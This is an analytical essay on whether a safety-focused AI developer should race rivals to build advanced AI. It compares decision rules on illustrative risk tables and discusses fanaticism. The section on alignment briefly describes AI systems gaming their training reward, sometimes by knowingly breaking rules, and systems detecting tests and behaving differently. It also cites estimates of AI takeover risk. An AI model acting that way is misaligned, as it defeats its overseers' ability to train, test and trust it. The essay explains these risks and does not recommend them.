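# Whether a Safety-Focused AI Developer Should Race: Comparing Decision Rules Under Extreme Uncertainty

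## The choice between racing and holding back

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence believe that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. One reason they give for building it anyway is that other developers will build it regardless, and with less care. Whether that reason is good enough depends partly on engineering and politics, but also on ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain.

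A developer races when it develops advanced AI as fast as needed to reach it before rivals, accepting some loss of caution. It holds back when it develops advanced AI more slowly than it could, or not at all, whether alone or as part of a joint slowdown. A catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

The case for racing goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who co-founded it later that year, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if so, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from a lawsuit and from OpenAI's releases. Katja Grace, who disputes the argument, gave a fuller version in Time in 2023,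 in which a safer laboratory that pauses may leave everyone's future to a more reckless one, perhaps in China. Anthropic, a company whose founders wanted to make AI safer, has its own version. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this version does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### The argument in premises

Supporters usually argue from three premises, but their conclusion does not follow from those alone. The list below adds two premises that they tend to leave unstated.

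1. Advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. (Fact)
2. Others will build it whether or not we do. (Fact)
3. We would build it more safely than they would. (Fact)
4. A lower chance of catastrophe is worth what racing costs, to us and to other people. (Value)
5. Where every option leaves some chance of catastrophe, we should pick the one whose possible outcomes, weighed by how likely they are, come out best. (How to choose)
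6. So we should try to be first. (Conclusion)

The truth of the factual premises doesn't depend on what anyone wants, though nobody can yet check them properly. The premise outsiders dispute most often is that others will build AI regardless. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to, and add that one's own conduct affects what the opponent does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it far from clear that China and the United States are racing at all. However, both papers are mainly about states, and commercial competition among AI companies in San Francisco is not in doubt.

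The argument also has a factual gap. Its premise about safety compares two possible winners, but the developer has to choose between racing and holding back. Racing may push every developer to hurry. If it does, a careful winner becomes somewhat more likely, but whoever wins will have rushed more. The argument therefore also needs the factual claim that the benefit of a likelier careful winner outweighs the harm of the added haste.

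The value premise depends on whose interests count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a state should race out of national self-interest, because losing would endanger its security and prosperity. They distinguish this from the moral claim that a country should race because its victory would be much better for the world. A safety-focused developer makes a moral claim of this kind, but it also stands to profit from winning, so its moral and self-interested reasons are easy to confuse.

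People who agree on every probability can still disagree about values. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks life under a rival's AI would be hardly better than extinction might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control to avoid that life. Someone who thinks such a life would be bad, but far better than extinction, would refuse the same gamble.

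The premise about how to choose gets the least discussion. Two developers could agree on the facts and on the value of each outcome but still choose differently, because only one of them is willing to risk a great deal on favourable odds.

### What alignment is, and why it may cost speed

Much of the fear of catastrophe comes from the alignment problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an aligned AI system, roughly, as one that acts as its users or designers intend. This is hard to achieve because developers do not write a system's goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward the system for behaviour they like, and the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways in which this goes wrong. Capable systems often find unintended ways of collecting the reward, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules.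 And even when a system behaves well, the trainer does not learn why, because many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only later, in situations that training did not cover.

Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A system far more capable than humans could do great harm without malice, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, for instance by using up resources people need.

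An AI race is a contest in which developers act mainly to reach some very powerful form of AI before the others. The usual finishing line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at least as well as the most competent humans across all kinds of mental work. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, ordinary competition becomes a race when developers believe the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They observe that there is no race for gross domestic product because growth has no such finishing line. If powerful AI brought no decisive advantage, the loser could eventually catch up.

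Safety work takes staff, computing power and above all time, and developing AGI without regard to safety is, as Rendall and colleagues put it, faster and easier. In a small example from November 2026, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the company's chief executive calls this delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland is estimating the time needed to align superintelligence, meaning AI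 well beyond human ability, with high confidence, whereas Anthropic's delay was for improvements before one training run. A developer that slowed down for as long as Lifland thinks necessary while its rivals did not would lose the race.

Slowing AI progress can also slow alignment research, because researchers need capable systems to study and may come to use them as fellow researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this among the main arguments for racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts the point for the models of 2023, which were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei argues that with the models of 2026, even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

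A lead over rivals can make AI development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead, proposed to "cash in" part of the lead on alignment work when the danger came close. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes a government that would want to use its lead this way. The same objection applies to a company, whose lead improves safety only if the company is willing to give some of it up. That will be hard for a company that believes second place is ruinous.

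### Probability, utility and rules for choosing

An everyday gamble is enough to introduce the ideas that the rest of the problem needs. All its numbers are illustrative.

A traveller has a plane to catch. The motorway is quick and leaves time for breakfast at the airport, but one morning in ten it jams and the traveller misses the plane. The back road never jams, so the traveller always catches the plane, but it is too slow to leave time for breakfast.

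A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an outcome is, here 0.1 for a jam and 0.9 for a clear road. It may come from traffic records or, where there are none, express how confident the traveller is. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the purpose of choosing. Suppose the traveller gives 100 to catching the plane with breakfast, 85 to catching it without breakfast and 0 to missing it. As with degrees of temperature, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. For this traveller, catching the plane without breakfast rather than missing it (a gap of 85) is worth between five and six times as much as adding breakfast (a gap of 15).

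The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The motorway's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. The back road has only one outcome, so its expected utility is 85. A traveller who maximizes expected utility therefore takes the motorway.

That is one decision rule, a method for choosing among options based on their possible outcomes. Another traveller might compare only the worst outcomes on each road, 0 and 85, and take the back road. The two travellers agree about the traffic and the value of breakfast, and differ only in their decision rule.

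Four kinds of rule bear on the decision to race:

- Under expected utility, one chooses the option with the highest sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities, however large the utilities may be.
- Under bounded utility, one chooses by the same sum, on a scale that no outcome, however good or bad, can exceed.
- Under risk-weighted expected utility, a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak, one chooses by a sum in which worse outcomes can count for more than their probabilities alone would make them count.
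- Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and related rules apply similar caution to the probabilities themselves or to the regret a choice might bring.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The traveller does not know whether the road will be jammed this morning. This is uncertainty about which outcome will occur, which probabilities are meant to handle.

The traveller may also be new in town and unsure whether jams happen one morning in ten. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. It can change the answer, because the back road has the higher expected utility if the chance of a jam is above 15%.

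How good or bad the outcomes are is also uncertain. If the plane is the last one that would reach a dying parent in time, a utility of 0 for missing it may be much too high. If that utility is below −50, the back road is the better choice even if the other road jams only one morning in ten.

A developer of advanced AI faces all of these in a severe form. Experts do not agree even on how much AI will change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026, a panel of experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be like that of electricity, 24% that it would be like that of agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable with the rise of human beings. These levels measure the size of the change, not whether it is welcome. The developer also cannot expect good and bad outcomes to average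 out, as someone who drives to the airport every week can, because nobody gets to try again after an extinction.

The probabilities are even less well established. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from well-known people in the field. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

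These are prominent people with well-known opinions, and they do not all mean the same event. Some count only extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Larger groups give less extreme figures, but these are also uncertain. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance that AI would, by 2100, cause a disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. This event is narrower than catastrophe as defined above because it excludes a loss of control without deaths, but also broader because it includes disasters from which humanity could recover. The fivefold difference does not measure the harm of haste alone, because the rapid scenario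 also contains far more capable AI.

Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who gives them. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% among the audience at a Harvard event, who answered a slightly adapted version of the question before the event began. People who attend an event on AI risk are not a representative sample, but researchers who choose to work on AI or its dangers are self-selected too.

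Part of the disagreement seems to come from different views of what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Unfamiliarity may explain their lack of worry, but it is just as possible that people who see little danger don't read about AI safety. Averaging the two clusters' risk estimates would produce a figure that neither group believes.

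Even an agreed figure for the chance of catastrophe would not be enough to decide whether to race. Nearly all published estimates concern the overall chance, but a developer needs to know how that chance would differ depending on whether it or a rival developed advanced AI first. There is much less evidence about that difference.

The third uncertainty is about how good or bad the outcomes would be. These values can change the decision, as the traveller's choice depended on whether missing a plane rated 0 or −50. Advanced AI that went well might cure diseases and end a good deal of poverty, but it is hard to say how much better that future would be than an ordinary one. It is harder still to say how bad extinction would be, because that depends on whether, and how much, the lives of people who might otherwise have been born count. Depending on the answer, extinction is anywhere from about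 as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive to many orders of magnitude worse.

A developer deciding whether to race starts by listing its options, their possible outcomes and the probability of each outcome. It works out which option maximizes expected utility when the stakes are very large, and how the answer changes if it caps utility, gives extra weight to worse outcomes, or judges each option by its worst case. Next it allows for the possibility that it is wrong about its own safety and predicts how its rivals will respond. If racing still looks right, it must decide which means are permissible. It can then apply this reasoning to a real decision, the one Anthropic has been making since 2021, before asking which questions the decision rules have settled and which they leave open.

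## Listing the options, outcomes and probabilities

A decision table for the choice to race has a row for each option and a column for each outcome. Each cell holds the probability of that outcome if the developer takes that option, so every row adds up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) also describes a layout whose columns are states of the world. For example, a cook who adds one more egg to an omelette gets a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten, and the cook's choice has no effect on which state the egg is in. This layout is awkward for an AI race because the obvious states are "we win" and "a rival wins", and which of them comes about depends partly on whether the developer races.

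### The options

People who argue for racing often compare only two options, winning the race or leaving it to someone worse. A developer has at least five:

- It can race.
- It can follow closely behind the leader, staying good enough to matter without trying to be first.
- It can race only under conditions that it states in advance.
- It can hold back alone.
- It can seek a joint slowdown, in which it holds back together with its rivals.

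The case for following is that a follower might keep part of the benefit of leading and do less of the harm. Anthropic hopes to raise safety standards by setting an example that other companies copy. Amodei thinks a leading company can do this more forcefully, but acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. He does not estimate how much of the benefit a follower would keep or how much of the harm it would avoid.

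Conditions on racing can concern the technology or the rivals. Amodei gives a condition on the technology when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would struggle to tell when that condition had been met. Lifland proposes a condition on the rivals. The United States would first pause AI research and development and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. A plan with several steps, like this one, can take up a single row of the table.

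A developer that holds back alone can do so to very different degrees. Anthropic's six-week delay to its main training run is a partial example, because its other research continued. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A row marked "hold back" should therefore include the length of the delay and the work it covers.

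People most often leave out the option of a joint slowdown. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspects that they picture slowing down as either terrorism or an implausibly utopian global agreement, and lists eleven more ordinary possibilities. For example, researchers could agree in advance on precautions for particular situations, or investors could move money from building more capable models to understanding existing ones. Grace also complains that people plan on behalf of a "we" that is too small. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

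In a later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) separates what people are doing from what is in their interest. Many groups are building AI very fast, but this does not show that doing so is their best move, even selfishly. Anyone who assumes it is will also assume that rivals' behavior cannot be changed, and will give up on coordination before trying it. How rivals would respond is an empirical question. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on an economic model in which one firm's credible commitment to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too.

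### Two outcomes and the break-even margin

The simplest useful table has only two outcomes, a catastrophe and a good future. All the numbers in this two-outcome example are illustrative.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the developer wins and 20% if a rival wins. The difference, 10 percentage points, is the developer's safety margin. If the developer holds back, a rival wins for certain and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If it races, it has a 40% chance of winning, but one more racer makes everyone hurry, which adds 2 points to the risk whoever wins. Those 2 points are the acceleration cost. The chance of catastrophe if the developer races is then

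0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 22% = 4.8% + 13.2% = 18%.

Racing is 2 points safer than holding back. To see how far this depends on the numbers, let d be the chance of catastrophe if the developer wins without the added hurry, m the safety margin, a the acceleration cost and p the chance of winning if the developer races. Holding back gives d + m. Racing gives

p(d + a) + (1 − p)(d + m + a) = d + m + a − pm.

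Racing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe only if pm is greater than a, which means m must be greater than a/p. The break-even margin is thus the risk added by acceleration divided by the chance of winning, which here is 2/0.4 = 5 points. The developer's margin of 10 points is twice that, provided its estimate of its own safety is right.

The term d has dropped out. A developer that thought the risks were 40% and 50%, instead of 10% and 20%, would reach the same answer, because the margin would still be 10 points. But the answer depends heavily on the chance of winning. If that chance were 10% instead of 40%, the break-even margin would rise to 20 points and the same developer should hold back. A company that is one of several evenly matched racers therefore needs to be much safer than the others for its entry to help.

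The harm from acceleration is harder to estimate than the chance of winning, and it is not the only harm from racing. Grace wrote in Time that whether rushing makes sense depends partly on how much the danger rises when another party speeds up, and partly on how much one party's safety work reduces the risk for everyone. This shared benefit of safety work can make holding back safer than it looks. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models from 2022, the opponent puts all its effort into capabilities but benefits from half of the developer's safety work. AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. With those numbers, the developer does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because this brings its opponent halfway to full safety.

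The same thing can happen in the two-outcome example. If a developer that held back used the time for research that made the rival's AI 3 points safer, holding back would give 17% and racing would still give 18%. The break-even margin would rise to (2 + 3)/0.4 = 12.5 points, assuming a racing developer would have no time for such research.

A developer that has decided to race must also decide how many corners to cut. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, derives a test for this from a model with two players. A developer should move effort from safety to capabilities only if

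(proportional fall in the developer's chance of a safe result) / (proportional rise in its chance of winning) < (proportion of value lost if the rival wins instead)

In the two-outcome example, the chance of a safe result is 88% if the racing developer wins and 78% if a rival wins. If a safe result is equally good whoever achieves it, a rival's victory is worth about 11% less than the developer's own. A cut in safety that lowered the developer's figure from 88% to about 87% would then be worthwhile only if it raised its chance of winning from 40% to more than about 43.5%. The post also shows how a much grimmer conclusion can follow from assuming, as its first model does, that whoever spends more on capabilities wins for certain. Under that assumption, a developer can secure victory by accepting slightly more risk, so each side keeps cutting safety. That incentive weakens if extra spending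 raises the chance of winning only gradually.

### What a missing option does to the answer

The comparison so far covered only two options, and racing came out ahead. The table below adds the other three, again with illustrative numbers. If the developer seeks a joint slowdown, the assumed chance of achieving one is 30%, and the assumed chance of catastrophe during it is 5%.

| Option | What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
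|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% chance of winning, 2 points of added risk | 18% |
| Follow closely | 15% chance of winning, 0.5 points of added risk | 19% |
| Hold back alone | A rival wins | 20% |
| Seek a joint slowdown, and hold back alone if it fails | 30% chance of agreement | 15.5% |
| Race only if a joint slowdown fails | 30% chance of agreement; otherwise a late start, with a 30% chance of winning and 2 points of added risk | 14.8% |

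Racing at once now ranks third, although none of the numbers in its row has changed. It looked best before because the only other option in the table was holding back alone. Someone who works through a two-row table in good faith may not notice that the choice of rows determined the result.

Whether seeking a slowdown is safer than racing at once depends on how likely agreement is. If the developer would hold back after failed talks, the chance of agreement must be above 2/15, or about 13%. If it would race after failed talks, the chance must be above 1 in 14. People who think China or the other companies will never agree can put in a lower number, but they should not delete the row. Opponents of racing can make the opposite mistake by comparing the 18% risk from racing with the 5% risk from a successful slowdown, which ignores the chance that talks fail.

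Following closely also belongs in the table. It ranks fourth here, but it would be safer than either racing at once or holding back alone if the safety margin were between about 3.3 and 6 points.

### Why two outcomes cannot separate the rules

If there are only two outcomes and a cautious developer and a bold one accept the same probabilities, they mostly cannot disagree about whether an 18% or a 20% chance of catastrophe is better. Let b be the utility of a catastrophe, g the higher utility of a good future, and c the chance of catastrophe.

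If c is the probability of catastrophe, b the utility of catastrophe and g the utility of a good future, then expected utility is cb + (1 − c)g, or g − c(g − b). Since g − b is positive, expected utility falls as c rises. The option with the lower probability of catastrophe therefore has the higher expected utility, however much worse catastrophe is than a good future.

Bounded utility uses the same formula but limits the values of b and g. As long as a good future still has a higher value than a catastrophe, the order of the options cannot change.

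Under Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, one starts from the worst outcome and adds the improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting it:

b + r(1 − c) × (g − b).

Here r is the risk function, which turns the probability of getting a given outcome or better into a decision weight. It is 0 at a probability of 0 and 1 at a probability of 1. A cautious chooser might use r(x) = x². With b = 0 and g = 100, racing then scores 0.82² × 100 = 67.2 and holding back 0.80² × 100 = 64. These scores are lower than the expected utilities of 82 and 80, but in the same order. If r always rises with the probability, as the proof requires, the option with the lower chance of catastrophe always scores higher. Buchak's definition requires only that r never falls as the probability rises, so a function that was flat between 80% and 82% would produce a tie.

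Maximin ignores the probabilities. Catastrophe is the worst possible outcome of both options, so they tie, and they would still tie if one carried a 1% risk and the other 99%. The Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, gives a tie for the same reason. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has extended Buchak's rule so that it can prioritize the worst outcomes as maximin does without producing these ties.

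The proof relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. With only two outcomes, the option with the higher chance of the good future dominates, because the good future is the only level to reach. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes stochastic dominance as a sufficient test of rational choice under uncertainty, partly because it is much weaker and less controversial than the usual axioms of decision theory. Someone can accept it without taking a view on how bad extinction is or how much caution is reasonable.

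The rules can therefore recommend different options only if there are at least three outcomes. Even then they may agree, because one option may dominate the others.

### The three-outcome example

The next example adds a middling future between catastrophe and flourishing. In it, people survive and stay in control, but their lives fall far short of what advanced AI could have made possible. The two options are racing and holding back within a joint slowdown already under way. The probabilities and utilities are illustrative.

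| | Catastrophe (utility 0) | Middling future (utility 50) | Flourishing future (utility 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Hold back within a joint slowdown | 5% | 70% | 25% |

The slowdown is much safer but less likely to lead to a flourishing future. It might last too long or become a permanent ban. People alive today would also have more to lose from a slowdown than their descendants. Grace notes that a short delay is fine for later generations but could mean that the present generation dies just before a utopia arrives.

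A gap this large in the chance of catastrophe is not outlandish. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allowed about ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody tried to prevent it. These estimates can't go directly into the table because they depend on how hard the world tries, not on what a single developer does.

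Neither option dominates. The slowdown is more likely to lead to at least a middling future (95% against 80%), but racing is more likely to lead to a flourishing one (50% against 25%). Which option is better therefore depends on the utilities and the decision rule. Racing has the higher expected utility, at 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 65 against 0.7 × 50 + 0.25 × 100 = 60 for the slowdown.

That result depends heavily on giving the middling future a utility of 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the standard way to set a middle outcome's utility is to find a lottery between the worst and best outcomes that one would find just as desirable as the middle one. A utility of 50 means that one would be indifferent between a middling future for certain and a coin toss between flourishing and catastrophe. Many people would reject that coin toss, which suggests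 that they value the middling future more highly. If its utility were above 62.5, the slowdown would have the higher expected utility.

However, a person might think a middling future is only half as good as a flourishing one and still refuse the coin toss because they dislike gambling with everyone's survival. The standard method cannot distinguish this person from someone who values the middling future more highly, because it assumes that both choose by expected utility. Buchak's rule separates the value of an outcome from the attitude to risk. A fair comparison of the rules must therefore keep the middling future at 50 throughout, or it will count the same caution twice.

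### Mistakes in framing the table

A common mistake is to enter a 0% chance of catastrophe for holding back, as if the baseline (what happens if the developer does not race) were free of risk. In the two-outcome example, this would make racing seem to raise the chance of catastrophe from 0% to 18%, when racing actually lowers it from 20% to 18%. Even if nobody built advanced AI, there would still be pandemics and nuclear weapons. Supporters of racing sometimes make the opposite mistake and give no value to a world in which AI has not yet arrived. *AI development incentive gradients* points out that the value of such a world includes the chance of a good outcome later. If people are likely to be wiser by then, waiting may be worth more than pressing on.

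Another mistake is to treat a rival's victory as certain catastrophe, entering 100% where the two-outcome example has 20%. On that assumption, almost any developer should race, however careless it is, because even one with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe would be less likely to cause one than the rival. The calculation would also omit the risk added by acceleration if the rival wins, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

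A subtler version of this error gets the rival's probability right but gives its safe victory the same utility as extinction. A developer can reasonably assign a rival's victory a lower utility than its own, because the rival may have worse values or may lock its values in before anyone has thought them through. Grace doubts that the difference should be large, since most people with vast intelligence at their disposal might create something like a utopia. Whatever the difference, a rival's safe victory needs its own utility above that of catastrophe, and many people would rate it as a middling future.

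Leaving out the middling future is the most misleading mistake, because it can make either option look better. Suppose someone redraws the three-outcome example with two columns. If they count middling futures as good, racing has a 20% chance of a bad result and the slowdown 5%, so the slowdown dominates. If they count anything short of flourishing as a failure, racing has a 50% chance of success and the slowdown 25%, so racing dominates. Each two-column table seems to settle the choice whatever one's attitude to risk, but the full table leaves it open. The two-outcome example also has no middling future, so its break-even margin shows only whether racing makes a catastrophe less likely, not whether a safer but duller future would be worth accepting.

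## Applying expected utility when the stakes are very large

In the three-outcome example, racing has an expected utility of 65, and holding back as part of a joint slowdown has an expected utility of 60. A developer that maximizes expected utility therefore races, although racing is four times as likely to end in catastrophe. Whether it should accept that higher risk depends on how strong the arguments for maximizing expected utility are.

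### Two arguments for the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose means to one's ends. The theory's defenders argue from theorems about consistent preferences and from long-run results.

The best-known theorem comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. They assumed that a reasonable person's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

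- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so if both options come with the same chance of some third thing. A developer that prefers racing to holding back should not change its mind on learning that an asteroid might make the choice irrelevant.

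Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a utility and picked the option with the highest expected utility.

The continuity axiom rules out refusing every risk of catastrophe, however small. Nobody could live by such a refusal. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. The independence axiom is more controversial, and Buchak's rule drops it.

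The theorem derives a person's utilities from their preferences among gambles and doesn't determine what those utilities should be. Showing that a future with a million times as many happy people has a million times the utility therefore requires a separate moral argument.

The long-run argument relies on the law of large numbers. If someone takes the same gamble many times with independent results, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Someone who always picks the option with the highest expected value will therefore do well in the long run.

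An insurance company has good reason to maximize expected utility because its outcomes average out over many gambles. This reasoning is weak for a developer, which can't try again after an extinction. If a developer planned to take the gamble of racing ten times, with a 20% chance of catastrophe each time, it would have about an 11% chance of getting through all ten.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects more generally that people live once, and too briefly for very unlikely rewards to arrive. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, and their gambles can average out even if one person's do not. That works for gambles with separate results, but extinction would end everyone else's gambles too. Wilkinson adds in a footnote that the world plausibly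 contains infinitely many decision-makers, but a developer would have a weak case if it relied on decision-makers in distant galaxies to balance its losses.

The theorem is therefore the better argument for using expected utility in a one-time choice. But it leaves the developer free to choose its utilities, and some utilities lead to results that are hard to accept.

### When the middling future stops counting

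Suppose the developer raises the utility it assigns to a flourishing future from 100 to 1,000,000 and changes nothing else. This number is illustrative, like all the others in the example. Racing now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,015, and holding back has 0.7 × 50 + 0.25 × 1,000,000 = 250,035.

A much riskier alternative to holding back is a gamble with a 74% chance of catastrophe and a 26% chance of flourishing. Its expected utility is 260,000, compared with 250,035 for holding back. A developer with these utilities would therefore choose the gamble, accepting a rise in the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 74% to raise the chance of flourishing by one percentage point.

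This happens because the middling future, though the most likely result of holding back at 70%, supplies only 35 of that option's 250,035 points. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of the best outcome, which is 26% with the gamble and 25% with holding back. At the original utilities, the gamble would have scored 26 and holding back 60.

The gamble has a higher expected utility than the slowdown once the utility of flourishing passes 3,500, which makes a flourishing future 70 times as good as a middling one.

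Someone who finds this absurd might blame the utilities rather than the rule. If catastrophe has a utility of 0, a middling future 50 and a flourishing one 1,000,000, the rule favors giving up a certain middling future for a gamble between flourishing and catastrophe whenever the chance of flourishing is above 1 in 20,000. Almost nobody would accept odds that low, so almost nobody's utility for flourishing is that high by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which infers utilities from the gambles a person would accept. People get such large numbers by instead adding up the value of all the lives a future would contain.

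### Arguments for and against fanaticism

Fanaticism is preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently great good to any certain modest good. Wilkinson defines it more exactly as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that getting V with that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Choosing the wild gamble is not fanatical in this sense, since 26% is not tiny, but by the same arithmetic a one-in-a-trillion chance would be the better choice if V were large enough.

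In Wilkinson's main example, a donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One would use the money to prevent a death from malaria, with certainty. The other would use it for physics research that has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. The research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson finds it intuitive to choose the malaria charity but distrusts that intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

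Wilkinson argues for fanaticism through a series of trades, without assuming expected utility. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Reducing that probability by a further millionth of its value seems worthwhile if the number of lives rises enough, and so does the next reduction. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet each step seemed like an improvement. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must say that at some step no increase in lives, however large, could make up for such a small reduction in probability. Wilkinson admits that some people would rather say this than accept fanaticism.

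A second argument starts from Wilkinson's view that multiplying every value at stake by the same amount should not change which gamble is better. Anyone who agrees and still rejects fanaticism must accept the strange conclusion that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, an astronomically large good at the lower probability is no better than a trivial good at the higher one.

The argument Wilkinson thinks most damaging involves the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation about which historians know little. Suppose someone is comparing a safe option with a risky one, and cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, including what happened there. Neither option changes the past, but if they are uncertain enough about how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, adding that uncertainty to both options can make the risky one stochastically dominate the safe one, so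 they must prefer it. Yet they know that if they studied the Indus Valley and settled the question, they would no longer think the risky option better, whatever they found. Their current judgement therefore contradicts the one they know they would reach with more information. Fanatics avoid the contradiction because they prefer the risky option with or without that information, provided its possible reward is large enough.

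Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023), shows that fanatics also violate the general principle behind the Indus Valley argument, that one should not judge against what one knows one would conclude with more information. If fanaticism is true, there can be a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes, each larger and less likely than the one before, that is better than every prize it could pay. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for this lottery and can swap it, for a small fee, for a ticket in a separate but identical lottery. Whatever the first ticket turned out to be worth, the fanatic would then want to swap. But before the draw the two tickets are equally good, so paying the fee would be foolish.

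Russell finds a similar conflict in a related argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Narrower versions of the principles, with stronger supporting assumptions, do lead to fanaticism, but Russell thinks every resulting consistent position is very strange. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that one cannot tenably hold all the intuitions against fanaticism together. The debate has therefore given a developer neither a justification for ignoring small probabilities nor a comfortable theory for acting on them whatever they imply.

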